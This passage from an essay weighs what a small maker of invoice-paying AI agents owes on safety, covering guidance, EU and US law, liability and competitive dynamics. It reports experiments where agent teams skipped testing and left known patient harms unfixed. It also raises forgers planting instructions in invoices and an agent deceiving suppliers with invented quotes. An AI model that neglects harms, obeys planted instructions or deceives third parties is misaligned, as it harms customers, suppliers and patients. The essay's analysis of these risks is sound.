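A small toolmaker usually can't examine the model's internal workings or find out what was in the training data, and it can't correct a fault at its source. Reed and colleagues point out that model developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work closest to where the harm happens. Information about risks often doesn't reach them, most likely because of commercial confidentiality.

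The firm can still ask the model company for notice before the model changes, the results of any tests for deception and prompt injection, and a contact for reporting failures. A customer paying $500,000 a year may not get all of this, in which case it has to trust the model less and rely more on its own limits on what the model can do. The firm shouldn't sell a product that would be safe only if the model had some property that nobody outside the model company can check.

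### When the product is a team of agents

The firm might build version 3 from several agents, with one reading contracts, another writing emails and a third agreeing payment dates. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that each behave well alone often don't behave well together.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% brought the average to $1,445. The models therefore had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the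 other.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that couldn't talk to each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A toolmaker therefore can't assume that a team of agents will behave better because the model is more capable.

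The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it if they noticed that it was missing sick patients, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

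The best results came from making one programmer agent the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the score by 26 points, the specification alone by 15 and the two together by 32. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the system, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

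The safety score rewards caution, so software that treated every patient would get a perfect score. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. But a safety lead and a two-page specification are cheap, and the invoice firm can try both on its own product. It would also need to test version 3 as a whole on the same 500 suppliers, rather than testing each agent separately.

The experiments involved no human teams, though they drew on older research into why bystanders and organisations fail to act. A 20-person firm can easily have the same problem, with the programmer assuming the tester checks for forgeries and the tester assuming the bank does. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of research on organisations, lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible practice. The firm should therefore give one employee responsibility for the safety of the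 whole product and the authority to delay a release.

### What machine-checked proofs change

Some safety work that used to be far beyond a small firm is getting easier. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, whereas testing only checks examples. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a later project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

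Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each fuzz test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checks it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. If Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version. The project covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs.

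Lim and colleagues also show how a correct proof can give false assurance. Their example is a short library that opens a file, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz test reads only once, and the proof for that test holds. But if a program reads a 64-byte file in two steps of 40 bytes, the library doesn't account for the first 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end, which could crash the program or expose private data. The proof covers only one way of using the library, but customers who see "verified" will probably assume it covers all uses. Lim and colleagues want proofs that cover every legitimate use. They have released test programs for 29 libraries as a challenge, though they admit that these are harder to prove.

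The invoice firm could benefit straight away by choosing a verified library to open files that strangers send its customers. It could also ask an AI model to look for ways to break its payment program's two main rules, that no payment leaves without a matching approval and that no customer goes over its daily limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that an Anthropic engineer got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts that had a model restate some code in formal mathematics. They add that such a run finds bugs but doesn't show that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but Lim and colleagues reached much the same conclusion.

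Which checks a firm can reasonably skip depends on how much time and money they take. Five years ago, nobody would have blamed a 20-person company for not proving its payment program correct. A company now has less excuse for skipping a bug search that takes an afternoon. A full proof is still optional, and even a perfect one couldn't show that the clerk had looked at the account number.

### What current guidance expects

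Three documents come up most often when a small maker looks for guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and firms can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet it. Securight's *Governance and Compliance*, a guide for companies that use agents, recommends particular attention to the standard's controls on outside suppliers. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is the newest of the three, and the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

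| Guidance | What it recommends | What it would mean for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Four functions: govern (assign roles), map (understand the setting and its risks), measure (test) and manage (act on the results) | A named person, the hazard list, the tests and a way to switch the product off |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented management system with policies, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews | Much the same work, plus records that an auditor can follow |
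| Singapore | Limits on agents' powers, human approval at important points, technical controls, and information and training for users | Payment limits, the approval queue, the test bills and instructions for clerks |

Singapore's framework is the closest fit. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives making a payment as an example of what agents can do and lists unauthorised or erroneous actions as a risk. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the framework also recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need, and having a way to take them offline. The framework is meant for organisations that deploy agents, which describes the invoice firm's customers more than the firm. Customers who follow it will send the firm questions, and a one-page safety case would answer most of them.

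The NIST framework and the ISO standard are both meant for organisations of any size, but getting certified is a bigger burden for a firm of 20 people than for one of 20,000. A certificate also shows only that a firm has a system for managing AI, and a firm with excellent records could still pay the wrong supplier. None of the three documents specifies how many wrong payments are too many, so the firm has to decide that itself and be ready to defend its decision.

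### Steps aimed at the industry's direction

The steps so far concern the firm's own product. To influence where the industry is heading, the firm could also choose suppliers by their safety record, avoid advertising more autonomy than is safe, share what it learns from incidents, and support sensible rules.

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. J. O. Urmson's example in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have blamed him for not doing it. At the other extreme, someone who could prevent a serious loss by making a phone call usually has a duty to do so.

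The firm has a duty to advertise honestly. If it sells version 2 with the slogan "never think about bills again", clerks will stop checking the bills, and the safety case depends on them doing so. The slogan also encourages customers to expect other software to run unattended, but the firm has enough reason to drop it without considering the rest of the industry.

Sharing incidents is often a duty too. If the firm discovers that forgers are hiding instructions in invoices and that rival products probably have the same weakness, a note to the other makers would take two hours and could save their customers a lot of money. The note would also help the rivals, but that is a weak reason not to send it. Publishing the firm's entire collection of forged invoices would go further than duty requires and might help forgers.

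The firm's obligation is less clear when it chooses a supplier. If two models cost the same and work equally well, the firm should buy from the company with the better safety record. If the safer company charges 10% more, buying from it costs the firm an extra $50,000 a year and has almost no effect on the industry. Paying the extra is admirable but optional, unless the safer model also makes the firm's own product safer. Safety records are also hard to compare, since a company that reports ten incidents may be more careful than one that reports none. The firm might learn more by checking whether a supplier publishes its tests, warns customers about changes and answers reports of failures.

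Supporting rules can mean anything from answering a government consultation to months of work on a standard. The firm doesn't have to do any particular one of these, but it would be odd to do nothing, year after year, while knowing of problems that only common rules could fix. This fits Kant's idea of an imperfect duty. A person with an imperfect duty to help others must help sometimes, but can decide whom to help and how. Similarly, a toolmaker could choose one or two such tasks each year to suit its knowledge and budget.

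### Whether this is too much for 20 people

Critics may say this work is reasonable to ask of a large company but unfair to ask of a small one. The cost depends on the firm, but a rough guess for version 2 follows, with staff time at $100 an hour.

| Work | Hours before release | Hours each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list and safety case | 40 | 24 |
| Permissions, payment limits and hold on new accounts | 100 | 15 |
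| Error tests and forged invoices | 120 | 80 |
| Logs and alerts | 100 | 60 |
| Stop switch and drills | 40 | 16 |
| Incident reports | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 410 ($41,000) | 225 ($22,500) |

The first year's work costs about $40,000, or $100 for each of the 400 customers, and preventing about ten losses of $4,000 would cover it. This is a real expense, but far too small to ruin a firm that spends $500,000 on model access. The estimate would be much higher for version 3.

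Philosophers discuss a similar worry as the demandingness objection, usually in connection with charity. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Critics reply that this would require people to give away most of what they have, and that morality can't require so much. Applied to the industry's direction, Singer's principle might require the firm to spend its profits on AI safety research until it was close to failing. The objection is strong there, which is why most items on the industry list are optional or leave the firm free to choose.

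A tight budget is a much weaker excuse when it comes to the firm's own product, because taking care not to harm people is different from helping them. It limits what the firm may sell more than it limits the care the firm owes. A small restaurant that can't afford a refrigerator may not serve raw fish, even if that seems unfair when the hotel across the road can, but it can serve something else. Likewise, a firm that can't afford to test version 3 can sell version 2, and one that can't afford to protect bank keys can sell version 1 or leave payments to a specialist company.

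The number of employees is also a poor guide to how much harm a firm could do. When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in 2012, Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users. It makes more sense to scale safety work to what the tool can do and how many people it affects.

The critics are right that fixed costs hurt small firms most. For a start-up with 20 customers, the same $41,000 would be about $2,000 per customer. A buyer who insists on an ISO certificate may also reject a careful small maker and choose a careless large one. A trade association could help by providing shared test sets and ready-made payment controls. Without these, a start-up might reasonably begin with three or four customers, low payment limits and a person who checks every payment, and do the rest of the work as it grows.

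## Whether a firm may wait for regulation

A firm can put off spending its $41,000 on safety work until a law requires it. According to the fifth premise, waiting would leave the risk unaddressed for too long. Whether that is right depends on which laws already cover the firm and whether upcoming laws will cover it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It classifies AI systems mostly by the use their makers intend.

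| Class | What it covers | When its rules apply | The invoice software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Practices such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm | Since February 2025, for the original list | Not affected |
| High-risk | Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as lifts | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for products | Not affected as sold |
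| Transparency | Systems that converse with people or generate text, images or sound | Since 2 August 2026 | Version 3, which writes to suppliers |
| Everything else | Most software | No special rules, apart from a duty to support staff training | Versions 1 and 2 |

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Firms that had spent money preparing that spring gained no legal advantage over firms that had waited.

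The maker of Version 3 already has a legal duty to ensure that suppliers know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark the text as machine-made in a form that software can detect. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December to add the marking. Signing the European Commission's voluntary code of practice may make it easier for firms to show that they comply.

For versions 1 and 2, the Act leaves the firm with little except the duty to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since July the Act has stated that the firm need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so an afternoon's training might be enough. The Act doesn't require the firm to test version 2 on forged invoices or build a stop switch, and it still won't in December 2027, because paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list.

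### How the invoice software could become high-risk

The Act treats some narrow tools as low-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system used in one of the listed areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs, for example, "a narrow procedural task". The maker must write down why the system qualifies before selling it, but the exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

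This could surprise the invoice firm. Its logs record how long each clerk looked at a bill before approving it, which is a sensible safeguard. Suppose a customer asks for a dashboard that ranks clerks by speed and accuracy, so that managers can decide whom to keep. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions as an example of a listed use, and a ranking of individual workers is a profile. A few days of programming would therefore turn a low-risk payment tool into a high-risk employment tool.

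Marketing can have the same effect. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product that its maker presents as suitable for almost anything can count as intended for high-risk uses if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but a firm that sells invoice software as "the agent for every office decision" is taking a legal risk.

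A customer might also use the firm's logs to build its own ranking. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over its maker's legal duties. The invoice firm would then have to supply technical documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its software into a high-risk system.

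Article 25 also requires a firm that sells a high-risk product to have a written agreement with its model supplier about the information, technical access and help it will receive. This would be very useful to a 20-person firm, which may not get those things just by asking. Another part of the Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for firms that build on them. But the broader help is only for makers of high-risk systems, and only once the postponed rules begin, so the maker of version 3 still has to bargain for it.

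The postponement also includes a grace period. A firm that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares firms from rebuilding old products, but it also rewards them for releasing early and changing little afterwards. A large enough safety improvement might itself count as a significant change and bring the model under the new requirements.

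The Act relies on encouragement for everything below the high-risk class. *Article 95*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires EU and national authorities to promote codes of conduct under which makers of other systems voluntarily adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements. Those include risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the firm's safety case for version 2 covers much the same things. EU legislators evidently thought such work could be worthwhile for products on which they didn't impose it.

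### Liability for defective software

From 9 December 2026 the EU will also have stricter rules on compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume a defect or a link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and it can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

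Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. A company that pays $40,000 to a fraudster therefore can't claim, and neither can a supplier that runs out of cash because 40 customers paid late. This gives the invoice firm almost no new reason to be careful. A 20-person maker of automatic braking software has much more reason, because its mistakes can injure people.

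According to Product Law Perspective (2026), products already on sale stay under the old rules until a substantial modification or update. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A firm that wrote a careful hazard list at the start may therefore be better able to update its products without bringing them under the new rules.

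Most of the invoice firm's legal exposure in Europe comes from older law. The firm is bound by its contracts with customers, national courts can hold it liable for negligence, and it may need a licence for version 2 because starting payments from other people's accounts can be a regulated service.

### The United States and China

In the US, the firm's main exposure is to contract law and tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs outside contracts. A person is negligent in tort if they fail to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

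B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose confirming new bank accounts costs the firm $2,000 and would prevent five losses of $4,000 a year. The precaution costs a tenth of what it saves in its first year, so leaving it out looks negligent.

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had decided a case about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers. No statute required them, and most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A firm that waits for regulation may therefore still be held liable for failing to act.

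This threat is weaker for invoice software than for tugboats. Many American courts won't allow a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, at least when the parties have a contract. The customer then has to rely on the contract, which may limit compensation to a year's fees. A supplier deceived by version 3 has no contract with the firm but might sue it for misrepresentation. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

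Other state AI laws mostly apply to other kinds of companies. California's best-known AI safety statute, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than any maker of narrow tools uses. The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His executive order can't repeal a state law, but it makes a compliance programme built around one state's statute a poor investment. Ordinary contract and tort law applies with or without these statutes.

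China may legislate sooner. Its government announced in November 2026 that it was planning AI legislation. An invoice firm with Chinese customers has reason to follow this, but it has no rules to comply with yet. The government included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

### The case for acting first

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

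For the invoice firm, the changes that become hard to reverse are mostly on the customers' side. When version 2 is new, every customer still has a clerk who knows the suppliers, and an approval step takes that clerk a few minutes a day. Two years after the firm makes approval optional, 100 customers may no longer have anyone doing the clerk's job. If a wave of forgeries then shows that approval was necessary, the firm can restore the approval button in an afternoon, but those customers will have no clerk to check the invoices.

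The royal commission's concern with dust also shows that people who act early may work hard on the wrong problem. Collingridge recommended relying less on forecasts and preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. This favours approval steps, logs and stop switches, which are useful whichever prediction about AI comes true, over heavy spending on one scenario.

Another argument compares postponed safety work to debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham used the comparison in 1992 for hurried code, which saves time now but creates extra work later until somebody fixes it. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied it to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), pointing out that such debt builds up unnoticed because changing one input can alter the behaviour of the whole system.

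Suppose keeping the bank keys away from the model takes 100 hours of work before release. If the firm waits until 400 customers have connected their accounts, each connection needs three hours of rework, or 1,200 hours in total. At $100 an hour, the work costs $10,000 now or $120,000 later. Even ignoring any thefts in the meantime, doing it now is cheaper if the chance of eventually having to do it is more than 1 in 12. A law could force the firm to do it, but so could a large customer, an insurer or a security incident.

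It's reasonable to wait for some safety work, such as a full proof that the payment program is correct, because it will probably get cheaper. The argument from debt applies to work that gets harder as customers join, such as separating permissions, and to habits that customers will find hard to give up. Comparing delay to debt also makes it look more responsible than it is. A borrower usually has to repay a loan, but if the founders sell the firm before the thefts begin, its customers will bear the losses.

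In "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when the threat of lawsuits gives firms enough reason to be careful without regulation. He argued that liability works well when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, which is probably true of invoice software. It works badly when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

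A small firm with access to many bank accounts can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose it has assets of $2 million and no insurance, and there is a 1% chance each year that a thief will use its keys to steal $20 million from its customers. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20,000. A precaution that costs $50,000 a year and prevents the theft would save $150,000 a year overall, but it would leave the firm $30,000 a year worse off. Insurance helps, particularly if the insurer checks the firm's security before setting a price. EU law requires insurance or a comparable guarantee from firms that need a licence to initiate payments, but a firm outside those rules may have neither.

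Losses can also go uncompensated because each one is too small to justify a lawsuit. If version 3 cheats 2,000 suppliers out of $300 each, they lose $600,000 in total, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer over $300.

The worst harms are the hardest to compensate, since a court can't collect damages large enough for a disaster that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the defendant many times over. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a partial solution. When an AI does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. This might work for risks that cause smaller accidents first. But it is a proposal to change the law, so a firm can't use it to justify relying on today's courts.

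Autonomy makes it harder to deal with harm afterwards. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine or a human agent depends on what its owner could foresee and what precautions they took. An AI agent chooses its own means to a goal, so many of its errors may be unforeseeable, and a victim might then have no claim. They also conclude that supervision after the event is no longer an effective way to manage risk. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise doubts that monitoring and enforcement will control agents whose decisions can't be interpreted and are made at great speed and scale. Version 3 could send misleading emails to every supplier in its database before anyone had read the first reply.

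### The case for waiting

In the safety case for version 2, the firm's staff decided to accept about ten forged payments a year. The suppliers and banks of the firm's customers had no say. Many people think elected bodies should decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to everyone affected and can be voted out, while a firm's managers answer to its owners.

This objection is weak because the firm can't avoid choosing. If it releases version 2 without any tests, it has accepted some number of forged payments without knowing what the number is. Being more careful than the law requires also doesn't overrule a legislature, since the law sets a minimum. The objection is much stronger when a firm wants to decide for others, for example by getting its practices written into an industry standard that its rivals have to follow. The objection also gives the firm a reason to publish the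 number of forged payments it expects and ask customers whether they accept it.

Private standards produce winners and losers. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied international standard-setting bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization, and found that the winners tend to be those who get good information early and are well organised in their own countries. A 20-person firm seldom sends anyone to committee meetings in Geneva. If three large makers of accounting software write the standard for payment agents, they may require whatever they already do. A rule that every maker must keep a round-the-clock security team, for example, would look responsible but remove most of their small competitors.

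Early standards can be wrong. In 2003 Bill Burr of NIST, the US standards institute, wrote guidance recommending that passwords include special characters and be changed regularly. Companies widely adopted it. People responded by changing "Password1!" to "Password2!", which hardly slowed attackers. The institute reversed the advice in 2017, and Burr said he regretted much of what he had done. If toolmakers agreed today that a clerk must approve every payment, clerks might similarly click through 500 bills without reading them. An industry standard is also harder to drop than a practice one firm adopts on its own, so it can remain in use after the reasons for it are gone.

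Voluntary action can also prevent better rules. In experiments for "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and asked what regulation they wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

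If AI is similar, the invoice firm can add its own approval step with little worry, because no legislator will drop a bill on account of one small company. A trade association's code that every toolmaker signs is more likely to stop a bill, even though it would protect more customers at first. The firm can reduce this risk by also supporting a legal minimum. A company that advertises its voluntary safeguards while lobbying against a law that would require them gives people good reason to suspect its motives.

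The objections about standards and lobbying concern what firms do together or in public, so they do not justify the invoice firm leaving its bank keys where the model can access them.

### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of waiting in "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" (1970). He argued that executives work for a company's owners and should usually make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on a social cause than law and custom require is using other people's money. Friedman thought this was in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for governments.

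Friedman also ruled out deception and fraud, so version 3 may not invent a rival quote, even if no supplier could ever prove it. He objected to spending other people's money on social purposes, but accepted that an individual owner who gives up profit for such a purpose is spending their own. If the invoice firm's two founders own all of it, then on his view they may pay for as much safety work as they like, though they don't have to pay for any.

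The philosopher Joseph Heath starts from a similar defence of profit but reaches a stricter conclusion. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition usually leads them to produce what people want at the lowest cost. This breaks down in market failures, where a firm can push its costs onto others, hide what it knows or avoid competition. Laws correct many of these failures, but legislators are slow, and some rules would cost too much to enforce. Heath concludes that firms shouldn't profit from the failures that remain, because that profit doesn't serve the purpose that justifies pursuing profit.

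| Decision | Friedman | Heath |
|---|---|---|
| Let version 3 invent a rival quote | No, because it is deception | No, because it exploits what the supplier can't check |
| Spend $2,000 to confirm new accounts | Yes, if it pays for itself or the owners want it | Yes, if customers can't judge the risk themselves |
| Limit how many customers press one supplier at once | Only if it pays or the owners want it | Yes, if the delays destroy more than the customers gain |
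| Pay $50,000 more for a model from a safer company | Only if it pays or the owners want it | Probably not required, unless the cheaper model pushes costs onto others |

Friedman's and Heath's views differ most clearly on the third decision. Suppose each of the 40 customers buys $5,000 of goods a month from the same supplier. By paying 30 days later, they keep $200,000 of the supplier's money, which is worth $12,000 a year to them at 6% interest. If the delay also creates a 10% chance that the supplier fails, and its failure would destroy $300,000 of value, the expected loss is $30,000. Each customer's delay is legal and in its own interest. On Friedman's view, the firm may sell them the product that delays the payments. On Heath's view, it shouldn't, because it would be charging for a benefit to its customers that imposes a larger loss on somebody else.

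Critics of Heath point out that he asks firms to follow rules that don't exist. Managers have to guess what a well-informed legislature would require, and they will be tempted to guess low. His standard is also about efficiency, so it condemns the delays only if they destroy more value than they save. Someone who thinks it unfair for large customers to squeeze a small supplier would object either way. A firm that gives up profits its rivals keep may also lose customers to them. Heath recognises this problem, which Friedman's rule mostly avoids.

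The missing rule is harder to guess for some gaps than for others. Nobody seriously thinks a well-informed legislature would allow payment software to leave its bank keys unprotected, so the firm learns nothing by waiting for that rule. Reasonable people would disagree, though, about how many customers may press one supplier in a month. The firm could set a cautious limit, tell its customers why, and change it when a legislature or regulator chooses a better one.

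## What a firm owes when its competitors skip safety work

If the invoice firm limits how many customers may pressure one supplier, some buyers will choose a rival's product that has no limit. Most safety work puts the firm at a similar disadvantage, because it costs money that competitors don't spend. How much this affects the firm's profits and obligations depends on who bears the harm and what buyers notice.

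### One firm's sums

Suppose the safety work on version 3 costs $200,000 a year and prevents $1 million of expected harm, most of it to suppliers. The work is well worth doing for society. But the firm bears only 5% of the harm, or $50,000, in refunds and lost customers. If it cares only about profit, it won't spend $200,000 to save $50,000.

Suppose safety work costs a firm $200,000 and prevents $1 million in harm. If liability or insurance makes the firm bear 30% of that harm, the work saves it $300,000, leaving it $100,000 ahead. The firm would break even at 20%. At 30%, it gains from the work whatever its competitors do.

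Competitors' choices matter when one firm's failures hurt the others. Suppose ten firms sell software like version 3, and a scandal at one of them frightens customers away from all ten, so each firm bears 5% of the harm done by any firm's product. If all ten do the safety work, each pays $200,000 and avoids ten losses of $50,000, for a gain of $300,000. But a firm that leaves the work to the other nine pays nothing and avoids nine of those losses, for a gain of $450,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by skipping the work whatever the others do, so nobody does it, although all ten would be richer if everybody did.

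### When buyers ask for certificates

Now suppose an auditor certifies firms that do safety work. Once half the sellers are certified, buyers start to insist on a certificate, and a seller without one loses $250,000 a year in profit. The table compares each outcome with a market where nobody does safety work.

| What the other nine firms do | The firm does the work | The firm skips it, and buyers never ask | The firm skips it, and buyers ask once half are certified |
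|---|---|---|---|
| None does the work | –$150,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All do the work | +$300,000 | +$450,000 | +$200,000 |

When buyers never ask about safety work, a firm that skips it comes out $150,000 ahead, whether or not its competitors skip it too. When buyers do ask, skipping is better only if the others also skip. This is an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. Everyone doing the work and nobody doing it are both stable outcomes. Each firm prefers the first, but doubt about whether the others will do the work can keep it from doing its own.

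If the firm thinks that either all or none of its rivals will do the safety work, it should do the work when it thinks the chance that they all will is above 60%, because it risks $150,000 to gain $100,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that all its rivals will do the work isn't enough, because skipping it is most profitable when they all do it.

How much one firm can achieve depends on which problem it faces. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that acts alone prevents $1 million of harm from its own product. That is a lot, but it gives its rivals no reason to follow. In the assurance problem, a firm's effect depends on how many others already have certificates. The first firm to get one pays a net $150,000, and buyers don't react. When the fifth firm gets one, half the firms have certificates and buyers begin to insist on them. Each of the other five then does $100,000 better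 with a certificate than without. If they all get one, the fifth firm's decision has led to $6 million less harm. The fifth firm also ends up $100,000 better off, because its five rivals' safety work spares it $250,000 of losses.

A firm can avoid having to go first by promising to get certified once four others have made the same promise. If too few sign, no firm has spent anything. But real buyers won't all change their minds at exactly 50%, and the firm may not know how close its market is to the point where they do.

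### What the main models assume

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the general form of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company does better by cooperating, which here means developing its product responsibly, if

p × a + (1 – p) × b > p × c + (1 – p) × d

where p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if the company cooperates alone, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Each term gives a factor that favours cooperation.

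| Factor | What it means | What ten toolmakers could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Let an outsider check and publish who has done the work |
| Shared upside | a is high | Agree on a certificate that buyers understand |
| Low exposure | b isn't too bad | Share test invoices, so that acting alone costs less |
| Low advantage | c is low | Persuade buyers or insurers to penalise firms that skip the work |
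| Shared downside | d is bad | Show how one firm's scandal would hurt them all |

In the example, the certificate works by cutting c from $450,000 to $200,000. Lower exposure also helps. If sharing test invoices halved the cost of the safety work to $100,000, the firm would need only 20% confidence in its rivals instead of 60%. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. More trust alone can solve only the stag hunt.

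"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" treats companies as caring only about profit, which it considers a worst case, and assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. It asks why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer it finds most plausible is that regulation, liability and buyers already make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause.

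*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a much more dangerous kind of competition, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 – *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

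If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

s = µ / (e × n)

or on complete safety if that comes to more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Against that, it already has a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and would then face the extra risk of disaster itself. The formula gives the point where the two effects balance.

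When µ (how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting) and *e* (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. A larger µ also lowers the risk. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

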